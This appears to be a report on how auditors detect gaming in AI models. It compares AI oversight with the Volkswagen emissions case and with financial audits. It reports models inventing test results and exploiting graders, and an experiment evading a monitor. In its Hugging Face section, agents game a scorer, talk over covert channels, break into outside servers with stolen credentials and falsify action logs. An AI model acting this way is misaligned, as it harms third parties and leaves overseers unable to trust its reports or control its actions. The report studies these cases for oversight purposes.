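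An early version of Mythos 5.1 invented a test result without admitting it in its text. In a chat with no tools for running code, it rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic's NLA output described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A reader who knew the model couldn't run code could already tell that the result was invented. The NLA output adds some evidence that the model represented the falsehood while writing it, which makes a careless error less likely.

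Digital Applied (2026), reviewing the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of gaming, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of a grader, and 6% involved active attempts to exploit it. The model rarely mentioned the grader in its text. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself, so an auditor who only ran the code would have missed it.

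Anthropic's broader figures on gaming come from transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another Claude model read episodes from every stage of reinforcement learning. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and received a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were much more common, at 20% or more of episodes in the environments that recent models shared. Staff reading transcripts also noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded guessing passwords. A full audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged hacks or made them possible. These findings required access to records but not to activations.

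Records were also more useful than internals for finding where gaming came from. Mythos Preview cheated on tasks increasingly often during later training, but Anthropic struggled to trace such changes to particular internal representations. In some cases, it found a likely source of the behavior by searching the training data for key phrases.

Access to internals may help most when an auditor can't get the training records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that secretly exploited errors in its reward model. AI agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. But the model's flaw was planted, so this doesn't establish that an NLA could replace the records of a real training run.

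### If reasoning stops being readable

All the grey-box methods depend on reasoning that people can read, and developers have incentives to let it become less readable. Shorter reasoning takes less compute. Text also conveys less information than activations can. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an activation consists of thousands of numbers. A developer could design a model that passes activations directly from one step of reasoning to the next, without turning them into words. Such a model might reason more efficiently, but it would leave no transcript.

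Current evidence doesn't show a steady decline in how legible and faithful models' reasoning is. Anthropic found illegible and unfaithful reasoning slightly more often in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less often than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

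In one experiment, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and 16% to 17% of the time when it could. Seeing the reasoning gave the monitor only a limited advantage because the model wrote very little of it, even at the highest effort setting. The experiment measures what the model can do when instructed, and doesn't show that it hides its reasoning by choice.

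This became a public policy question in November 2026. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argued that developers must not buy greater capability at the cost of being able to scrutinize their models. The same month, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

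perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i. If the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Private shorthand is less predictable than ordinary prose, so if the same scoring model gave higher perplexity for each new generation's reasoning, that would be an early warning that the reasoning was drifting away from normal language.

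Low perplexity is only partly reassuring, because fluent reasoning can leave out what matters. Yan and Hewitt's models wrote readable plans to stay within a word limit and then exceeded it. According to Mowshowitz, a new Apollo Research assessment at OpenAI will address the issue more directly by examining the claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If models stopped reasoning in text, auditors could still use fresh tests and training records, but they would lose their main evidence about whether gaming was deliberate and would have to look for it in activations. The o3 experiment would also have to change, because it depends on deleting sentences from the model's written reasoning. The nearest substitute would be steering, a white-box method.

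White-box access would not fully make up for the loss of readable reasoning. When METR checked o3's hidden reasoning for reward hacking, its staff could read the flagged passages. With a model that reasons in activations, they would have received lists of numbers, or an NLA's description of them. To trust that description, METR would need to know how the NLA was trained and whether the developer had also used it in training the model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy the reader, which would leave auditors with readable text that is no longer informative.

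## A real investigation: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They learned most about the agents' purpose by reading the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and what OpenAI let them see.

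### From a benchmark to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in, and the instructions rule out any other route. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

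On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

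Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had.

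This is specification gaming on a large scale. Unusually, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. An overseer who saw only the scores might have mistaken those failures for honest ones.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

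### What access the investigators had

Shortly before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators should establish what happened and what the agents were trying to do, trace the behavior to its origin in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work.

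The table compares the access on METR's list with what OpenAI provided.

| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behavior | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files |
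| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar incidents | Nothing |
| For deeper work, retraining without parts of the data | Nothing |

The main model, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the most obvious experiment, giving the model an impossible task again and changing one thing at a time.

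The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits to analyze the data. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. That left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

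The agreement allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the last one. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were also off limits.

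In this report's terms, the investigators had grey-box access and some records access. Their main sources were text, and they had no activations from the model that did most of the damage. METR's proposal, as The Decoder reports it, doesn't include access to activations either, and focuses more on running the models and searching the training data.

### Checking that the records were complete

An outsider who receives records from a developer has to ask what is missing. On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more before they left. They could not tell whether the transcripts covered most of the attack.

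On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then used a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board to collect a much larger set of transcripts, and invited the investigators back.

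In the new set, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. If p is the share of messages written by agents outside the set, the chance that at most one of 100 random messages came from outside it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.7%, so the investigators could be fairly confident that the agents in the set had written more than 95% of the messages. They put their coverage of the agents' activity lower, at just over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps.

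The test works only because the investigators had two separate records of the same events, the board and the transcripts. It can't detect messages agents exchanged outside the board, although searches of the transcripts suggested these were a small minority.

The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned, its answer to the question about concealment would have been badly incomplete.

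### What outsiders and security alerts revealed

Hugging Face could see the break-in but couldn't tell its purpose. KQED reports that the company disclosed the attack on July 16, describing more than 17,000 automated actions and a malicious dataset that ran code in its systems. Hugging Face recognized this as the work of an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know whose. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

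It took records from both companies to confirm the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, while following up an alert about its systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

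OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the store crashed on July 4, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

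OpenAI, the developer, had the most access and still missed the attack. Its staff had seen the message board but misjudged its importance. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it expanded the monitor after the incident with this behavior in mind, so the claim is little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar behavior.

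### Falsified action logs

Transcripts record an agent's actions alongside its reasoning, and an investigator would normally treat the actions as more reliable evidence. But agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Their automated search had also missed at least one case they knew about.

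OpenAI, however, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts the investigators read, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without knowing how OpenAI produces each log.

The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning. A search for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought found none, and agents often openly discussed their plans to tamper with the action records. The reasoning was therefore a useful check on the log in this incident. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning, but suggest that the agents may have learned that scorers don't read chains of thought because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, the check could disappear once a developer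 starts penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

### What the reasoning showed about motive

Early press accounts, including The Decoder's in July, said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report still says that the agents cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues disagree. They had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

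| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these judgments carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The order of events is better evidence of what the agents wanted. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answer to any task before they attacked, and that nearly all their remaining effort went into making those answers look legitimate. The agents therefore had little reason to steal answers.

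The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, protecting them better might have been enough. But agents trying to convince a scorer that they followed the rules will still have a reason to tamper with the scorer, however well the answers are hidden.

The reasoning also leaves little doubt that many of the agents acted deliberately. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another refused to take part because it recognized that the activity was malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Such ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In all 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting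 a human, and none of those agents did.

Outputs could not have supplied this evidence, because agents that mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise could have carried out the same intrusion. The investigators found no agent that had concluded it was part of the exercise. Activations might have helped to test whether the agents' stated motives were their real ones, since Yan and Hewitt's models gamed their tasks without mentioning it. But in this case the agents wrote about their cheating at length, and their actions fit what they wrote.

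### The missing training history

Wijk and colleagues could explain part of the behavior from the tasks. Impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways around them, and large budgets gave some agents days to keep trying. But most people would expect a well-behaved agent to give up and say so. Explaining why these agents didn't would require studying their training, which the investigators were not allowed to do. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators couldn't follow this up.

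OpenAI could search the training runs behind the main model, and it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to have, and that training had sometimes rewarded this too.

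The records also suggest that the message board originated in the models' training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes some of them generalized from this to improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The main model had also trained while the earlier message board was in use.

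This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the reward hacking that Anthropic found in its own training transcripts. But it relies on trends OpenAI measured in its own data, and a trend during training doesn't prove that a particular reward caused the attack. Retraining a model without the suspect tasks would be a stronger test. The outside investigators couldn't check the explanation or the data behind it, and didn't see OpenAI's report until both reports came out on August 26.

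They also couldn't check OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier that took a rare combination of events. METR had already documented 44 cases, across several developers, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers get. An outsider would need to run the models to confirm that.

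### A participant as the main reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Even at a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would have taken 65,000 hours to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

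GPT-5.6 Sol made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first review had made the behavior sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

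The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They read many messages and excerpts themselves, mostly ones that the model had picked out for them. This makes their positive findings more reliable than their negative ones, because they could confirm that an agent had planned to cheat by reading the quoted passage. They largely had to trust the model when it reported finding little evidence that agents had tried to deceive humans.

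A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but using one would have created another access problem. OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run someone else's model on its own machines.

### Redactions and the dispute over independence

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. It removed some figures, details of how the main model was trained and used, and part of the analysis of how the agents' computers were reset.

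It also limited the report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of those left out. Readers can examine the published excerpts, which support the finding about motive, but they can't judge whether those excerpts are typical or whether the paraphrases are fair.

The report partly makes up for this by opening with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. That is more informative than an unexplained gap, though readers still have to trust the investigators.

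Critics argue that this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions, supplied the data and edited the result, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, consider early access very valuable, and praise OpenAI for sharing more data whenever they showed that they needed it.

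The published findings suggest that OpenAI didn't dictate the investigators' conclusions. The report contradicts the company's account of the motive, describes falsified records that OpenAI plays down, and lists its own weaknesses in unusual detail. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the investigators were asked to examine. OpenAI excluded its training, its safeguards and its slow response, the subjects on which an outside finding could have embarrassed it most. In August the investigators could examine only what OpenAI had invited them to, though it has since agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company.

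## Vehicle emissions: what road tests showed and what software records proved

OpenAI could choose which questions outsiders asked about the attack on Hugging Face. Carmakers in the United States have less control over their overseers, because they can't sell a new model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Even so, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the country with a "defeat device", according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. This software recognized the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. An AI model that behaves better when it detects signs of an audit creates much the same problem for auditors, although Volkswagen's employees designed their software to cheat.

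### How the cars passed

Nitrogen oxides are among the main pollutants in diesel exhaust, and removing them can increase fuel use or wear out other parts of the exhaust system. To get a certificate, a carmaker tests its cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. In the main test, the car follows a prescribed series of speeds for 1,874 seconds, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). The EPA repeats the tests on some models in its own laboratory. It had one standard test in 1972 and has since added four, for highway driving, air conditioning, aggressive driving and cold weather.

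Anyone can repeat a standardized, public test, which makes it fair, but carmakers also know exactly what conditions their cars will face, as *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes. Volkswagen's cars passed, and running the same tests more often would have given the same result.

### What the road tests found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads with portable equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove the cars on five California routes that included highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, tested two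 of the cars in its laboratory.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A, a Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the US limit | About half the limit |
| B, a Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C, another make | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

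Some innocent explanations were unlikely. None of the cars had shown a fault code beforehand, and their engines were already warm on the road, when emissions should be lower than after a cold start. Car C met the limit on most routes, so a diesel could do so in ordinary driving. But Car C had a high reading on the mountain road, and nobody had accused it of having a defeat device, so a high reading doesn't prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues showed that two cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but they couldn't establish the cause.

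The university received only about $69,000 for the study, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, who also wrote that "Serendipity played a major role". Outside measurements can expose gaming only if somebody examines them. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the study, but people noticed this only when they went back to the data later.

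California's regulator investigated further. Contag and colleagues found that in December 2014, after that investigation had begun, Volkswagen apparently released software that was better at recognizing tests. Volkswagen eventually disclosed that its cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015). On September 18, 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation, 16 months after the university's report. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions at up to 40 times the limit.

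### A disclosure rule that depended on honesty

The EPA already had a rule that should have exposed the software. Carmakers must declare every "auxiliary emission control device", which means any part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the pollution controls in response. Most cars have software that does this, as Scientific American pointed out when the scandal broke. The rule allows a device that weakens the controls in normal driving only in four situations:

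- The standard tests substantially cover the conditions in which it operates.
- It protects the car against damage or an accident.
- It operates only while the engine is starting.
- It applies only to emergency vehicles.

In 1998, after cases against Ford and Honda, the EPA told manufacturers to disclose and justify each device. Volkswagen already knew about such rules because the EPA had brought a case against it in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices in about 25,000 cars.

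Volkswagen didn't declare the software in its diesels. The EPA gave the Inspector General three reasons for missing it: diesels were a tiny share of the cars on US roads, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. In AI audit terms, the EPA had records access, but the records contained only what Volkswagen chose to declare. The EPA's black-box tests couldn't expose a false declaration because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass them.

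The disclosure rule was more useful once the road tests had raised suspicion. Because failing to declare the software was already a violation, Volkswagen couldn't defend it as an engineering choice that regulators had been free to question.

European carmakers often had a better defense, because they could claim that their devices qualified for exemptions, such as one for protecting the engine. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. ICCT (2015) describes a wider practice of following the letter of the emissions rules but disregarding their purpose, which is specification gaming by companies. Road tests could measure the resulting emissions, but deciding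 whether an exemption applied required information about why the software changed the emission controls.

### What the software and documents added

Contag and colleagues supplied much of the missing technical evidence. They wrote a program that searches engine software for the kind of test recognition Volkswagen used, and ran it on 963 versions of the Volkswagen Group's software. The program finished analyzing 924 and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of those, at least one of the test-recognition checks was active. The versions covered eight years and more than a dozen models.

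The program took less than two minutes per version on average, at least 100 times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer. Road tests could also have shown high emissions in all those models, but they would have cost far more and would not have identified the mechanism. In at least 247 versions, Contag and colleagues also confirmed that test recognition changed the settings of the system that feeds exhaust gas back into the engine to reduce pollution.

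However, they knew what to look for. Their program detects devices that resemble Volkswagen's, and they didn't design it to catch a different kind that they found by hand in the Fiat 500X. Like a probe for a known form of reward hacking, it was good at measuring how far a known problem had spread, but a clean result would have been weak evidence that a car didn't cheat in other ways.

These researchers had no official access to the code's documentation. They downloaded some of the software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and got the rest from car enthusiasts, who also traded the supplier's technical documents. They couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, though the key parts matched the code. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computers, had created both devices and that the carmakers had enabled them.

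Code can show that a car behaves differently during a test, but not who approved that or what they knew. Prosecutors established those facts from people and records inside Volkswagen. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that supervisors working on a new engine in 2006 had realized they couldn't meet the stricter US limits and still attract enough customers. Employees then agreed to deceive regulators, and the deception lasted until 2015. During those years, the company's applications for certificates came with a signed statement about the safety of its emission controls.

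BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that much of this account came from an investigation Volkswagen commissioned from the law firm Jones Day. Volkswagen was facing criminal charges and had to accept the resulting statement of facts as true, which reduces the concern that it commissioned the investigation itself. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had no comparable power to make OpenAI answer questions it had excluded.

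Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to accept an outside monitor for three years. The company proposed candidates, but the government chose the monitor and could reject every candidate. To protect the monitor's independence, Volkswagen agreed not to hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years after the monitorship ended. The EPA reviewed proposed repairs, and its *Documents Related to Volkswagen Violations for Model Years 2009-2016* includes the modifications it approved.

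### Whether the reforms worked

A week after the notice of violation, the EPA told carmakers it would start screening for defeat devices. Its "special testing" varies the standard tests, adds new ones and measures emissions on the road. Manufacturers know the agency may use any realistic driving conditions, but they don't know which ones it will use.

The screening produced results quickly. The EPA began by testing every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model on sale in the United States. According to an official announcement republished by ScienceBlog, this led directly to a second notice against Volkswagen on November 2, 2015, over larger, 3.0-liter engines with emissions up to nine times the limit. The case against Fiat Chrysler is better evidence that the screening works, because regulators already had good reason to suspect Volkswagen. In January 2017, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using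 an illegal device in Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Ram trucks.

The EPA's Inspector General concluded in 2018 that the agency's controls now gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. But the agency had no written procedures for special testing, and its staff hadn't grown with their workload. The Inspector General worried that the EPA might drop the new tests if funds ran short. The audit couldn't measure what share of defeat devices the screening catches, because nobody knows how many exist. ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the open questions about US emissions.

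In Europe, Commission Regulation 2016/646 required carmakers to describe each strategy their software uses to adjust the pollution controls, including when and why it operates. The detailed file is strictly confidential. The approval authority can keep it or leave it with the carmaker, where officials can inspect it at any time. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a road test with portable equipment, though they could initially emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

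Officials can compare a car's behavior on the road with the explanation in the confidential file, but a carmaker could still leave something out of the file. For outsiders who can't see it, *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) describes a seven-step method that uses only vehicle tests to look for suspicious changes in the pollution controls, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

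Suspicious behavior may still not be enough to win in court. In July 2026, the High Court in London largely ruled in favor of five carmakers accused of using defeat devices, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The trial examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The judge rejected most of the main allegations but found some faults, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has also argued in a London court that buyers suffered no losses.

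### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Volkswagen case supports having AI auditors run realistic tests first, then giving them access to records and internals to explain the results. It is weaker evidence for what they would learn from the internals, because engine software consists of rules that people wrote. In Volkswagen's software, a single named variable recorded whether a test appeared to be under way, and the supplier's documents listed which parts of the engine control used it. An investigator could follow that variable through the code and see what it changed.

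Researchers have to infer from a neural network's activations whether it represents something like "this is a test", because it has no labeled variable for this, and the inference can be wrong. Even with ordinary code, Contag and colleagues relied heavily on technical documents to understand what they were reading. An AI auditor who receives a model's weights without records would have much less information to work with.

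Volkswagen's employees planned the cheating, so evidence of what they knew was also evidence of why the cars cheated. But a faulty reward can teach a coding agent to rewrite tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to. Staff emails could show whether the developer knew about the problem and released the model anyway, but probably not how the agent learned to rewrite tests. A disclosure rule like the EPA's would also miss any gaming that the developer hadn't discovered.

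Road tests are also harder to reproduce for AI. The university could put its own equipment in a Volkswagen and drive it as any owner would, and the software treated the trip as normal driving. An AI model may detect from the auditor's instructions that it is being tested. OpenAI's replays of real conversations come closer to a road test, but outsiders can't replay recent conversations unless the developer shares its chat logs.

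## Financial audit, bank and medical device inspections: what access to records changed

Prosecutors gained full access to Volkswagen's staff and files only after road tests had revealed its cars' excess emissions. Other American inspectors routinely read the records of banks, medical device makers and the firms that audit listed companies, even when no one suspects wrongdoing. Their experience is useful for judging what AI overseers could gain from permanent access to records.

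### Inspecting the auditors

An outside accounting firm checks a listed company's published accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. The firm's work papers record the evidence it gathered and the tests it ran. Investors see the opinion but not the work papers, and the opinion can read the same whether the audit was careful or careless.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board conducts annual inspections of audit firms with more than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, then read the work papers and question the auditors who did them. They also examine how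 the firm controls quality, including how it pays and promotes its partners.

In an investigation, the board can require an accounting firm to hand over its work papers and any other relevant document, wherever the firm is based, according to the text of the Act published by GovInfo. It can also inspect the firm's books to verify what the firm supplied. The board can only request documents and testimony from anyone else, including the firm's clients, and has to ask the SEC for a subpoena if they refuse. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies. The Act also requires auditors to keep work papers for seven years.

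The most serious kind of finding on a single audit is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been accurate, much as a coding agent that skipped its tests may still have written a working program.

### Countries that barred the inspectors

The Act also covers foreign auditors of companies registered with the SEC, but some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory. As a result, the board could inspect the auditors of some foreign companies listed in the United States but not others.

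Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality*, compared auditors open to inspection with auditors who were not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also did less "earnings management" (using accounting choices to make profits look better). The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began. The advantage appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

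Governments that admit foreign inspectors may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect audits, so Lamoreaux describes the result as an association. The measures are also indirect. An auditor who fears inspectors might issue more warnings than the facts justify, although the drop in earnings management is harder to explain by caution alone.

Inspections also seem to have improved work that the inspectors had no right to examine. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The auditor's first inspection improved these companies' audits, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection.

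Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, an early draft, used companies of this kind to ask whether lenders and investors cared. He matched each one with a similar company in the same country whose auditor had no SEC-registered clients and therefore faced no inspection. He then compared the changes in the two groups:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the average for companies with inspected auditors, C is the average for the matched companies, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose debt rises from 8.0% to 9.2% of assets in the first group and from 8.0% to 8.3% in the second. The estimated effect is 0.9 percentage points, because the other 0.3 points of the first group's 1.2-point rise would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and Shroff found that they had in earlier years.

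The PCAOB took an average of 863 days to publish its reports on these auditors, so Shroff could separate the effect of an inspection from the effect of publishing the report. The companies' accounts improved soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment didn't change significantly. After publication, long-term debt rose from 8.0% to 8.9% of assets (an increase of about 11.5%), and investment rose from 4.6% to 5.1% (about 10.9%). Better accounts apparently had little effect on a company's borrowing or investment until outsiders learned that the PCAOB had inspected its auditor. Shroff acknowledges that lenders may instead have needed more time to notice the improvement.

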